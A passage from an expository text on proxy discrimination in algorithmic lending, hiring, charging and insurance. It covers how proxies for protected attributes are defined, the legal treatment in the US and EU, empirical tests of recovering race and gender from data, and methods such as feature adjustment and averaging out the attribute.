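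They illustrate the definition with home loans in four ZIP codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. A bank uses a proxy for race if it accepts applicants from the mostly white areas and refuses those from the mostly Black areas. If it instead accepts applicants from one area of each kind and refuses those from the other two, it isn't using a proxy for race. Although it could have worked out applicants' race from their ZIP codes, the way it groups the areas is unrelated to race.

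Another bank hides its discrimination by using a different rule in each area. It accepts only applicants who are keen to borrow in the white areas, and only those who are not keen in the Black areas. If half the applicants in each area are keen, the bank approves half of each group, so comparing approval rates would show no difference. But the Black applicants it approves are the ones least likely to take the loan. This counts as proxy use because the program still contains a step that sorts areas by race, and that step affects who gets approved.

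Datta and colleagues require the association to run in both directions: the step must predict the attribute, and the attribute must predict the step. With enough features, the file as a whole will predict almost any attribute, and a definition that forbade using such a file would rule out most machine learning. They measure the association between a step X and the attribute A as

1 − [H(X|A) + H(A|X)] / H(X,A)

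Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|A) is how uncertain X remains once A is known, and H(X,A) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 1 if X and A determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. For the lender's neighbourhoods and groups, it is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72)/1.72, or about 0.16. Influence is how often the decision changes when the step's result is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person. If the lender refuses everyone in neighbourhood 1, the decision changes half the time.

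The definition makes proxies measurable, but whether the neighbourhood counts as one depends on the thresholds the auditor sets. The association of 0.16 looks weak, although the correlation between group and neighbourhood is 0.6.

The software also needs to see the model's code, because Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can have all four of these natural properties. A model that is influenced by the attribute itself should count as using it. Replacing the attribute with a perfect copy computed from other features shouldn't change the verdict, and neither should adding an input that the model ignores. A model whose inputs are all unrelated to the attribute shouldn't count as using it.

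Suppose a program approves an applicant if the recorded group matches a second feature that happens to always equal it. Changing the recorded group alone would change the decision, so the program uses the attribute. If the second feature replaces the recorded group, the program compares that feature with itself and approves everyone. Because the two features are always equal, this replacement isn't supposed to change whether the program counts as using the attribute. But if the program approves everyone, its decisions don't depend on any input, so it can't be using the attribute. Datta and colleagues avoid this contradiction by examining how the program is written, so an outsider who sees only a lender's decisions can't apply their definition.

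### Simple and complex proxies

The computer scientist Hilde Weerts and colleagues distinguish simple proxies, which are single features such as ZIP code, from complex proxies, which combine features.

A complex proxy can consist of features that are innocuous on their own. Suppose the lender records whether each borrower rents a home and whether each owns a car. In each group, half the borrowers rent and half own a car. But everyone in group 1 does both or neither, while everyone in group 0 does exactly one. The lender learns nothing about a borrower's group from either feature alone, but can determine it exactly from the two together. Checking each feature separately would miss this proxy. The method of Datta and colleagues could find it, provided the model contained a step that combined the two features.

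Nobody chose the combination, so it isn't a proxy under the intentional definition, and an order to remove proxies in that sense wouldn't cover it. Removing it would also mean deleting at least one feature that is harmless by itself. Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing the obvious proxies leads a model to less obvious ones.

### What follows in law

In American law, calling a feature a proxy can change which rules apply. If a court treats a lender's use of neighbourhood as a use of race, the case is disparate treatment, which is very hard to justify. If it treats neighbourhood as a neutral feature, the borrower can claim only disparate impact, which is easier for the lender to defend against. Where the law doesn't recognise disparate impact, the borrower has no discrimination claim over the use of that feature.

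A feature might also be part of the attribute rather than a proxy for it. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, for example, wheelchair use could be seen as a proxy for disability or as one form of it. Hu argues that some of the correlations a model finds with race are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. Hellman points out that the distinction often makes no practical difference, because a court that accepts the normative sense of "proxy" will judge the decision equally strictly either way.

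EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, and for most attributes the law allows only narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, which is lawful if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Some features are so closely tied to the attribute that using them is direct discrimination. In the Dekker case (1990), the EU Court of Justice held that refusing to employ a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for that reason. A lender's use of neighbourhood would normally be treated as indirect discrimination, because people of every group live in each neighbourhood. Hellman notes that the two categories are less sharply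 separated outside the United States.

The American government has recently moved towards the intentional definition. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance for universities and other recipients of federal funds. Under it, neutral criteria that function as proxies are unlawful if an organisation designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute. Its examples are "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The guidance goes further than *Feeney*, because under it the intention is enough to make a proxy unlawful. Hellman's university, which prefers certain students in order to increase racial diversity, would probably violate it.

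### Federal credit rules in late 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed the effects test from American credit regulation in July 2026, uses almost the same words. Under this rule, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it functions as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute. Under the effects test, a neutral practice that fell disproportionately on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means.

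Under this wording, a lender whose blind model puts a weight of 11 points on the neighbourhood isn't using an illegal proxy, because it has no such intention, even though it refuses most of group 1. Oddly, a lender that picks out neighbourhood 1 for cheaper loans to help group 1 does appear to be breaking the rule. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who is eligible for special-purpose credit programs, which are loan schemes for people who would otherwise be refused credit.

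The CFPB's main argument is that the credit statute lacks the kind of phrase the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims in employment and housing. Those phrases refer to the results of an action, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the housing law. The Court has never ruled on such claims in credit. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Two federal appeals courts had found that the statute covers disparate impact, and two more had assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. The CFPB replies that these appeals courts barely examined the text of the statute.

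The CFPB worries that the threat of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to take race into account. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, and many opponents argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB answers that proxies and pretexts for intentional discrimination remain illegal. That is true, but it doesn't help a borrower refused by a blind model if nobody intended the model to exclude anyone.

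The October lawsuit against the rule also challenges its limits on special-purpose credit programs, according to Rouzer. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry reported in August (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

Neither agency's decision changes the housing law, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under it. State laws also remain in force, and some states are moving towards stricter enforcement. California's legislature has passed a bill that would let the state increase its own enforcement, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). A national lender may therefore still have to justify using neighbourhood for some loans and in some states, even if it does not intend to discriminate.

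## Removing the proxies as well: what experiments show

Suppose a lender sets aside the dispute over what a proxy is and tries to delete every feature that reveals a borrower's group. It needs a way to find those features and to tell when it has deleted enough.

### Redundant encoding and the recovery test

After a lender deletes a protected attribute, the remaining features often still contain the same information, either in one feature or spread over several. Researchers call this redundant encoding. The standard test is to train a second model to predict the attribute from the remaining features, and accurate predictions show that the information is still there.

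Researchers usually measure how good the guesses are by AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the second model gives a randomly chosen member of group 1 a higher score for belonging to group 1 than a randomly chosen member of the other group, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect guessing gets 1. In the lender example, guessing from the neighbourhood alone gets 0.8.

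Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran this test on datasets that fairness researchers often use. The results varied a lot:

| Data | Attribute to recover | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 0.998 |
| Violent crime rates | Ethnicity | 0.98 |
| Incomes | Gender | 0.93 |
| German credit risk | Age (over 25 or not) | 0.79 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 0.69 |
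| Employment | Race | 0.68 |

They also showed why it matters whether a model can recover the protected attribute. In the income data, they relabelled every high-earning woman in the training set as a low earner, then trained a model without gender and tested it on correctly labelled data. The share of high earners that the model correctly identified was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men before the relabelling and 55 points lower after it. In the employment data, where race is much harder to recover, the same procedure widened the gap between racial groups only from 5 points to 9. A blind model can learn a bias against a group only to the extent that the other features reveal who belongs to that group, so a lender with biased records has a good reason to remove proxies.

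Ceccon and colleagues removed the proxies by repeatedly deleting the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, each time testing whether a second model could still predict the attribute from the remaining features. They continued until the second model did no better than chance. The bias they had planted did less damage as the attribute became harder to predict.

### How weak clues add up

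Many features that are each weakly correlated with a protected attribute can together identify a person's group about as well as one strongly correlated feature. A lender may therefore be unable to hide the attribute from its model by deleting a few features.

A clue's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of group 1 with the feature divided by the share of group 0 with it. Living in neighbourhood 1 has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. The lender's two groups are the same size, so the odds that a borrower belongs to group 1 start at 1 to 1. Learning that the borrower lives in neighbourhood 1 multiplies those odds by 4, to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent.

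Now suppose the lender deletes the neighbourhood and keeps 100 yes-or-no features, each true of 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0. Each has a correlation of only 0.2 with the group, and few reviewers would object to any of them. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and a "no" divides them by 1.5. A typical member of group 1 has 60 yeses and 40 noes. The noes cancel 40 of the yeses, and the other 20 give odds of

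1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1

A borrower's group can be guessed correctly 60 percent of the time from one of these features, 73 percent of the time from ten, and about 98 percent of the time from all 100.

This calculation assumes that the features are independent within each group. Real features overlap, so each one adds less new information. A real lender would therefore need more than 100 features, but some lenders have thousands.

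### Race in medical images

Proxies are hard to remove from medical images because nobody knows which parts of the image contain them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including on images from datasets the models had not trained on. Radiologists given the same task do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

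Gichoya and colleagues looked for the features that let models predict race from medical images. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density with 0.54. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65, while the models given chest X-rays exceeded 0.95. So the known physical differences between groups explain little of the image models' performance.

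They then damaged the X-rays to see when the model could no longer detect race. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The model still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. When they covered the regions it seemed to rely on most, its AUC was still at least 0.67. In most cases, a model that saw only one ninth of the image did almost as well as one that saw the whole image. They found no single region or level of detail that they could delete to remove the information about race.

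One earlier study had found much weaker recovery, with an AUC of 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect its training method was the reason, but they didn't have the data to check.

Later work hasn't found the source of the signal either. Speakers at the National Cancer Institute workshop reported that models can recognize race even from photographs of displayed scans. They suggested that the signal might reflect differences between groups in general health and disease severity. If so, a diagnostic model needs some of the information that reveals race, and deleting it would make the diagnosis worse. Information that doctors overlook can even help the disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) cites models that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays, which offer a way to reduce racial disparities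 in pain that doctors could not explain.

These experiments show that the images contain information about race, but not that diagnostic models use it. Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that such models wrongly mark Black patients and women as healthy more often than they do white patients and men. Using race could produce that pattern, but it could also have other causes.

### Anonymised résumés

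Employers often remove names from résumés before anyone reads them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much this hides from a language model. They started with 100 real job descriptions from Singapore and had a language model write one nameless résumé for each. They then made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a section whose languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. Including the originals, there were 4,100 résumés, and the qualifications were identical within each job.

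Eighteen language models predicted ethnicity and gender from the résumés. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. A perfect F1 score is 1, and the score falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it.

Tan and colleagues removed the added details one category at a time for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on ethnicity started at 0.972 and barely changed when they removed hobbies, volunteering and activities. When they also removed languages, it fell to 0.130. Gender was more like the hundred weak features. With only languages, the model scored 0.474, about the same as with no added details. Adding activities back raised the score to 0.774, then volunteering raised it to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980.

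The score of 0.130 doesn't show that an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the language field, because languages were the last category to be removed and the others were already gone. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) point out this problem and test directly whether other details reveal ethnicity when languages don't. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. Most also described activities and interests suggesting that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese.

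Nine models identified the intended group 76 percent of the time on average, even though they were allowed to answer that they couldn't tell. When the clues were explicit, every model was always right. When the clues were subtle, the models' success rates ranged from 9 to 69 percent. An employer can delete a language field automatically, but to remove these clues it would have to cut whole passages about what the applicant has done.

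Both studies used invented résumés and planted clues in them. The clues in the Singapore study were deliberately stereotypical, such as baking for women and mosque volunteering for Malays, and human volunteers who saw all the clues identified ethnicity perfectly. Real résumés probably reveal less on average, so the results for subtle clues are likely a better guide to them. Those results depend heavily on the model.

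### Does recovery change who gets hired?

Tan and colleagues also tested the models on hiring decisions. In one test, a model compared each variant with the original résumé, which lacked the added section, and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job.

In both tests, the best and worst groups were 6 to 7 percentage points apart on average. Chinese men ranked first most often. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. This order was fairly similar across models, and asking for an explanation before each decision did not reliably narrow the gaps.

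Some of the added details might be relevant to the job, since a robotics club could suggest technical ability. Tan and colleagues reply that the order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also ran a version in which only the stated language differed, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models, although none of the job descriptions required a language. Language could still be relevant, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and an employer might value Mandarin without listing it.

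Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on hiring, and they show that a test's design can create the appearance of one. When the models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, with no ties allowed, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. They also tended to choose a résumé with an additional section over one without, and a section with no ethnic clues did better than any of the ethnic versions. Once ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When the models scored candidates individually, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

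This criticism only partly applies to the Singapore study, which allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders. All the variants had the extra section, so a preference for longer résumés could explain why they did better or worse than the originals overall, but not why some groups' variants did better than others'. Counting top scores is more of a concern, because a candidate who scores one point below the best gets no credit. The two studies also used different models, countries and clues. Together, they are good evidence that language models can recover ethnicity from anonymised résumés, but much weaker evidence about how often this changes a hiring decision.

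### A neutral word that reveals gender

Software that writes a document sometimes puts the protected attribute into it. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female. They had several language models write a résumé for each pair, then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*.

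A simple model based only on which words appeared could still predict gender. Its AUC was 0.900 on résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 on those by a smaller open model, Qwen 3 8B. The most revealing word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the language models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use a form of *Fachmann* and Gemini *Profi*.

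The same method could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54. A more powerful model might do better, since this one ignored word order and context.

An employer should lose no useful information by removing a proxy like *Fachkraft*. The men and women had identical profiles, so the word reveals gender but nothing else about the applicant. Applicants can avoid the problem altogether by leaving their names out of the prompt. Proxies are harder to deal with when they also carry information about the outcome.

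### Race-blind charging

Prosecutors in California have removed race and its proxies from police reports on a large scale. A prosecutor reads the police report on a case to decide whether to charge the suspect. For *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) built software that hides race-related details in these reports and tried it in a large American county. The software hid names, locations, hair and eye colour, and explicit mentions of race. It also hid police officers' names, because a prosecutor might remember where an officer works.

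An expert who read the redacted reports could still guess whether a Black person was involved, with an AUC of 0.70. A model given only the alleged offences reached 0.63. Since a prosecutor has to know what the suspect is accused of, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concluded that the software was close to the practical limit of what redaction can hide. Charging rates didn't change much. The researchers had found little sign of racial bias in that office beforehand, so there may have been nothing for the software to correct.

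The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022) required prosecutors in the state to adopt race-blind charging by 2025. According to the California Senate's *AB 2778* analysis, a prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted information first decides from the redacted documents whether to charge. A second review then uses the full file. Offices can exempt some classes of crime, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors*.

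In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated both the law and their own redaction software, bc2, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. They tested bc2 on police reports from across the country, and it removed everything the law requires from 96.7 percent of them.

The law requires prosecutors to hide only race, names and skin colour. To test whether that is enough, Walia and colleagues had a language model rate the racial clues in 1,445 reports, in categories such as clothing, employment and vehicles. They then predicted whether the suspect was non-white from the clues that would remain after each kind of redaction. The AUCs below compare suspects within the same county, because a prosecutor always knows the county.

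| Information available | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After the redaction the law requires | 0.702 |
| After bc2, which also hides locations, hair and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only basics such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

The legally required redaction leaves an AUC 0.173 above the basics, and bc2 removes 0.075 of that, about 43 percent. These figures hold only if the software hides everything it is supposed to. They also measure what a statistical model can infer, and an experienced prosecutor may infer more or less.

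Walia and colleagues could have hidden more, but they think some details that suggest race should stay. For example, if a victim's statement is in African American Vernacular English, the prosecutor should probably read it in the victim's own words.

Their study also shows that a poor score on a recovery test can be misleading. They trained another model on numerical summaries of the full, unredacted reports, and its AUC was only 0.673, although the language model's ratings of the same reports had given 0.821. They concluded that 1,445 reports were too few for this model to learn from. That test alone would have underestimated how much the unredacted reports reveal. Although a high AUC proves that the information is there, a model may score poorly just because it isn't good enough to find it.

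It is still unknown whether race-blind charging makes decisions fairer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, that was planned to include about 49,000 cases at five sites. It compares the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and everyone else, with and without redaction. It also tests whether prosecutors charge more people overall when they see no names, perhaps because they feel less empathy. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended but did not give the results.

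### A test for single features

Lenders need a rule they can apply to thousands of features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, by Nirek Sharma, proposes one. Sharma works for the online lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test looks for any part of a feature's range that reveals group membership. It works as follows.

1. Divide the feature into regions. For a number such as income, these could be ten equal-sized bands of borrowers. For a category such as occupation, each value is a region.
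2. In each region, find the share of people who belong to the protected group.
3. Take the highest of these shares and compare it with a threshold, T. If it reaches T, the feature is a proxy.

Sharma uses the highest share because an average can miss a small part of a feature's range that reveals group membership. In one simulation, the share of group members jumped sharply in one part of a feature's range, reaching 78 percent. The feature's overall correlation with the group was only 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52, so a screen based on either measure would have passed the feature.

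The threshold can't be the same percentage for every group. If half of all borrowers belong to a group, a region that is 95 percent members has a likelihood ratio of 19. For a group that makes up 3 percent of borrowers, reaching 95 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 614, so a fixed threshold would almost never protect small groups. Sharma instead fixes the likelihood ratio, here called the Bayes factor and written B, and works out the threshold from it:

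T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all borrowers. With B set at 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half of borrowers and 83 percent for one that makes up a fifth.

The lender has to choose the threshold B. Neighbourhood 1 has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the neighbourhood is a proxy if B is 3 but not if B is 19. Sharma suggests calibrating B on features that reviewers already accept. Credit scores, for instance, differ between racial groups, but lenders and regulators generally don't treat them as proxies. This is practical, but the threshold then partly reflects existing habits.

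American lenders often don't know their borrowers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Those estimates blur the differences between regions, and Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. The method is least reliable for ZIP codes, the best-known proxy, because this correction doesn't work when the estimate of race already depends on the address.

### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

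Lenders usually delete a feature they have identified as a proxy. Sharma proposes changing its values instead. For example, length of credit history can reveal a borrower's age, so a lender could cap it at some number of years. The capped version would no longer single out older borrowers but would still help predict default.

To do this for any feature, Sharma trains a second model, the adjuster, which computes a correction for each borrower from the features that passed the test:

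adjusted value = original value + g(other features)

Training looks for corrections, g, that make the following as small as possible:

(highest group share in any region)² + λ × (average squared correction)

The first part penalizes the adjuster for revealing the group, and the second penalizes it for changing the feature more than necessary. A smaller λ allows bigger changes. Since borrowers jump from one region to another as their values change, the training uses a smoothed version of the highest share. The lender needs data on group membership to train the adjuster, but not to apply the adjuster to new applicants.

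Sharma tried this on 2018 census survey data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race" with B set at 3. People in that category were about 12 percent of the population but 29 percent of those without a high-school diploma. The results for one type of adjuster were:

| Education feature | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over deleting it |
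| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

The lightest of these adjustments brought education below the 28 percent threshold and kept 89 percent of its predictive value. Adding random noise was much worse, because education was useless to the model by the time the noise had lowered the highest share to 19.5 percent.

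The method's weakness is that it tests features one at a time. Each of the hundred weak features described earlier has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so all would pass even with B set at 3, although together they identify a borrower's group 98 percent of the time. Sharma acknowledges this and suggests that lenders deal with combinations by checking for disparate impact.

The adjuster never sees a new applicant's group, so it can correct for group membership only if the other features jointly reveal it. Those features then go into the lender's model unchanged. Because the correction is calculated entirely from them, a flexible enough model could learn the correction, undo it and recover the original feature. That may partly explain why so much predictive value survives. Although the adjusted feature alone reveals less about an applicant's group, the full set of features reveals as much as before.

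### What removal costs

To hide the group completely, a lender also has to remove combinations of features that reveal it, which can discard useful predictive information. In the lender example, deleting the neighbourhood removes both the 6-point proxy effect and the 5-point effect that applies equally to both groups. The lender then has to give every borrower the same forecast of 12.5 percent.

With more features, the lender can delete the most revealing one, then the next, and each deletion hides the group a little better and makes the forecasts a little worse. When to stop can't be determined statistically, because it depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up to hide the group. With B at 19, education in the California data isn't a proxy. With B at 3, a light adjustment is enough, and with B at 2, the threshold falls to 21 percent and the lender has to make a heavier adjustment.

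A lender cannot remove all information about the group and still make useful forecasts, because default is itself correlated with group membership. In the example, 19 percent of group 1 and 6 percent of group 0 default, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. If the lender had a feature that predicted default perfectly, 76 percent of the people it identified as future defaulters would belong to group 1. With B at 3, the threshold is 75 percent, so the test would flag that feature as a proxy.

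## Training with the attribute and averaging it out

Deleting proxies makes forecasts less accurate, and the lender has to decide which features to delete. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed keeping every feature and removing only the proxy effect. Counter-intuitively, this method requires the lender to train the model on the protected attribute so that the model won't rely on it later.

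The lender needs the attribute because it can't measure the proxy effect without it. In the blind model, living in neighbourhood 1 adds 11 points of risk, but the lender can't tell from the records that 5 of those points come from the neighbourhood and 6 from the group. Once the lender restores the group column, the model can weight neighbourhood and group separately.

The method has two steps.

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from A and the other features together.
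2. Forecast each applicant's risk from their actual features, but with A set to the population average instead of the applicant's own group.

The result is an averaged-out model. For an applicant from neighbourhood z, the forecast is

f(z) = Σₐ P(a) · E[Y|z,a]

Averaging out the attribute means taking the risk in a given neighbourhood for a member of each group, then averaging those risks, weighted by each group's share of all borrowers. The blind model differs only in its weights, which are each group's share of borrowers in that neighbourhood, P(a|z).

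Each group makes up half of the lender's borrowers, so the averaged-out forecast is 10 percent in neighbourhood 0, halfway between 5 and 15, and 15 percent in neighbourhood 1, halfway between 10 and 20.

| Group | Neighbourhood | Borrowers | Risk of default | Blind forecast | Averaged-out forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A=0 | Z=0 | 400 | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| A=0 | Z=1 | 100 | 10% | 18% | 15% |
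| A=1 | Z=0 | 100 | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| A=1 | Z=1 | 400 | 20% | 18% | 15% |

The weight on the neighbourhood is back to 5 points. The forecasts average 11 percent for group 0 and 14 percent for group 1. This 3-point gap comes from where people live, and the method isn't meant to remove it.

The averaged-out forecast is 5 points too high for everyone in group 0 and 5 points too low for everyone in group 1. The blind forecast is off by 2 points for most people, but by 8 points for those who live mainly among the other group. The blind model is more accurate overall, but in the earlier example with missed payments it ranked the safer of two applicants as riskier. The averaged-out model ranks them correctly, with a forecast of 15 percent for the safer applicant and 18 percent for the other.

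For a linear model, setting A to one half gives the same answer as averaging the forecasts for the two groups, but for other models it may not. A decision tree, for example, might split on whether A is below 0.6, so setting A to one half would treat every applicant as a member of group 0. The safe procedure is to run the model once for each group and average the results, as in the formula.

Ghili and colleagues use a variant they call "train then mask". They set A to 0 for everyone and add a constant to each forecast. With A at 0, the lender's forecasts are 5 and 10 percent, and adding 5 points gives 10 and 15 again.

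### Pretrial release in New York

American courts use risk tools to help decide which defendants to release before trial. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reviewed eight of the most common tools in criminal justice and found that none used race. Three also left out some likely proxies, such as education or neighbourhood.

To see how much difference averaging would make, Yang and Dobbie studied 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which New York City released a Black or white man before trial. Black defendants later missed a court date in 16 percent of their cases, and white defendants in 10 percent. Yang and Dobbie predicted these absences from eleven features, including age, past convictions and the current charge. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same features.

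When Yang and Dobbie deleted race, the weights on the other features barely changed. The largest change was for a drunk driving charge, which lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. No other weight changed by more than about 0.2 points. These proxy effects are small, although Yang and Dobbie describe those of common tools as substantial. The eleven features explain only 8.5 percent of the variation in race, so by the arithmetic for blind models, only about 0.3 of the 3.5 points should return through them. The model they tested was their own imitation of a common tool, the Public Safety Assessment. A model with thousands of features could have much larger proxy effects.

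They then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk under four models: one that used race, one that left race out, one that trained with race and then averaged it out, and one trained only on white defendants. The table shows what percentage of the released defendants would be Black under each model. Black defendants made up 75.8 percent of the sample.

| Defendants released | Race used | Race deleted | Race averaged out | Trained on white defendants |
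| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 63.61 | 69.49 | 70.40 | 70.29 |
| 70% | 69.01 | 71.83 | 72.20 | 71.75 |
| 90% | 73.84 | 74.28 | 74.33 | 74.49 |

If the city released half of all defendants, deleting race would raise the Black share by 5.9 points, and averaging it out would add another 0.9 points. Yang and Dobbie estimate that this last step would release about 1,700 more Black defendants over the five years and raise the rate of missed court dates among those released only from 8.38 to 8.40 percent. These estimates are based on defendants whom judges had released, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have come to court.

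### Choosing a reference population

Yang and Dobbie also propose training on white defendants only and applying the result to everyone, because biased policing may make Black defendants' criminal records less accurate. Weights estimated from white defendants would not be affected by those inaccuracies. However, the model would apply those weights to Black defendants' own records, so an arrest that resulted from biased policing would still count against them. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that they know of no systematic way to correct such records.

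In the lender example, training only on group 0 gives forecasts of 5 and 10 percent, which are group 0's risks in the two neighbourhoods. Living in the riskier neighbourhood still adds 5 points to a person's forecast, but the lender now expects 75 defaults when there will be 125. Other reference populations give different results.

| Reference population | Forecast, Z=0 | Forecast, Z=1 | Expected defaults |
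| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 only | 5% | 10% | 75 |
| One fifth group 1 | 7% | 12% | 95 |
| The lender's own borrowers | 10% | 15% | 125 |
| Group 1 only | 15% | 20% | 175 |

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a forecast of 15 percent or above. It refuses nobody if it uses group 0 as the reference population, everyone if it uses group 1, and the residents of neighbourhood 1 if it uses its own borrowers. All of these forecasts ignore the applicant's group in the same sense, so ignoring the group in that sense doesn't determine who gets a loan. If the lender instead makes a fixed number of loans to the safest applicants, the choice of reference population doesn't affect who gets one, because all four give the same ranking of the neighbourhoods.

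The ranking can also change when a feature matters more in one group than in the other. In the New York data, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points in the whole sample but by only 1.2 points among white defendants. Because of differences like this, the model trained on white defendants released slightly fewer Black defendants at a release rate of 70 percent than the model trained without race did.

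A company's customers may also differ from the population that a regulator wants to protect. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) let an insurer use its own customers to check whether it covers its costs, while a regulator uses another population to judge the effect on protected groups. They show that changing the regulator's population can change the measured effect on each group and which surcharges and rebates cancel out.

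### Discrimination-free insurance prices

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) applied the same formula to insurance in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. They describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as theirs, but add a mathematical justification and a correction for cases where the prices don't cover the insurer's costs. The formula allows any weights on the groups, provided they are the same for every customer. They call a price discrimination-free if it uses neither the protected attribute nor other features to infer it.

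With this approach, the insurer doesn't have to sort its features into proxies and legitimate factors. Lindholm and colleagues give two examples from health insurance. In some places a customer's native language reveals their ethnicity but has little effect on their claims, so a model that includes ethnicity should give language almost no weight. Diabetes may also be more common in some ethnic groups, but it directly raises medical costs, and the insurer would lose that information if it deleted diabetes from the data. If it averages out ethnicity instead, it can charge for diabetes without charging for ethnicity.

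They work through an invented portfolio of smokers and non-smokers:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smokers | 32 claims from 133 policies | 4 claims from 24 policies |
| Non-smokers | 28 claims from 131 policies | 48 claims from 301 policies |

A blind insurer expects 22.9 claims per 100 smokers and 17.6 per 100 non-smokers. Part of that difference arises because 85 percent of the smokers are women, who claim more often. Averaging out gender changes the figures to 20.0 and 18.4. Women account for 53.6 percent of the claims but would pay 47.8 percent of the total cost under blind prices and 45.7 percent under averaged-out prices.

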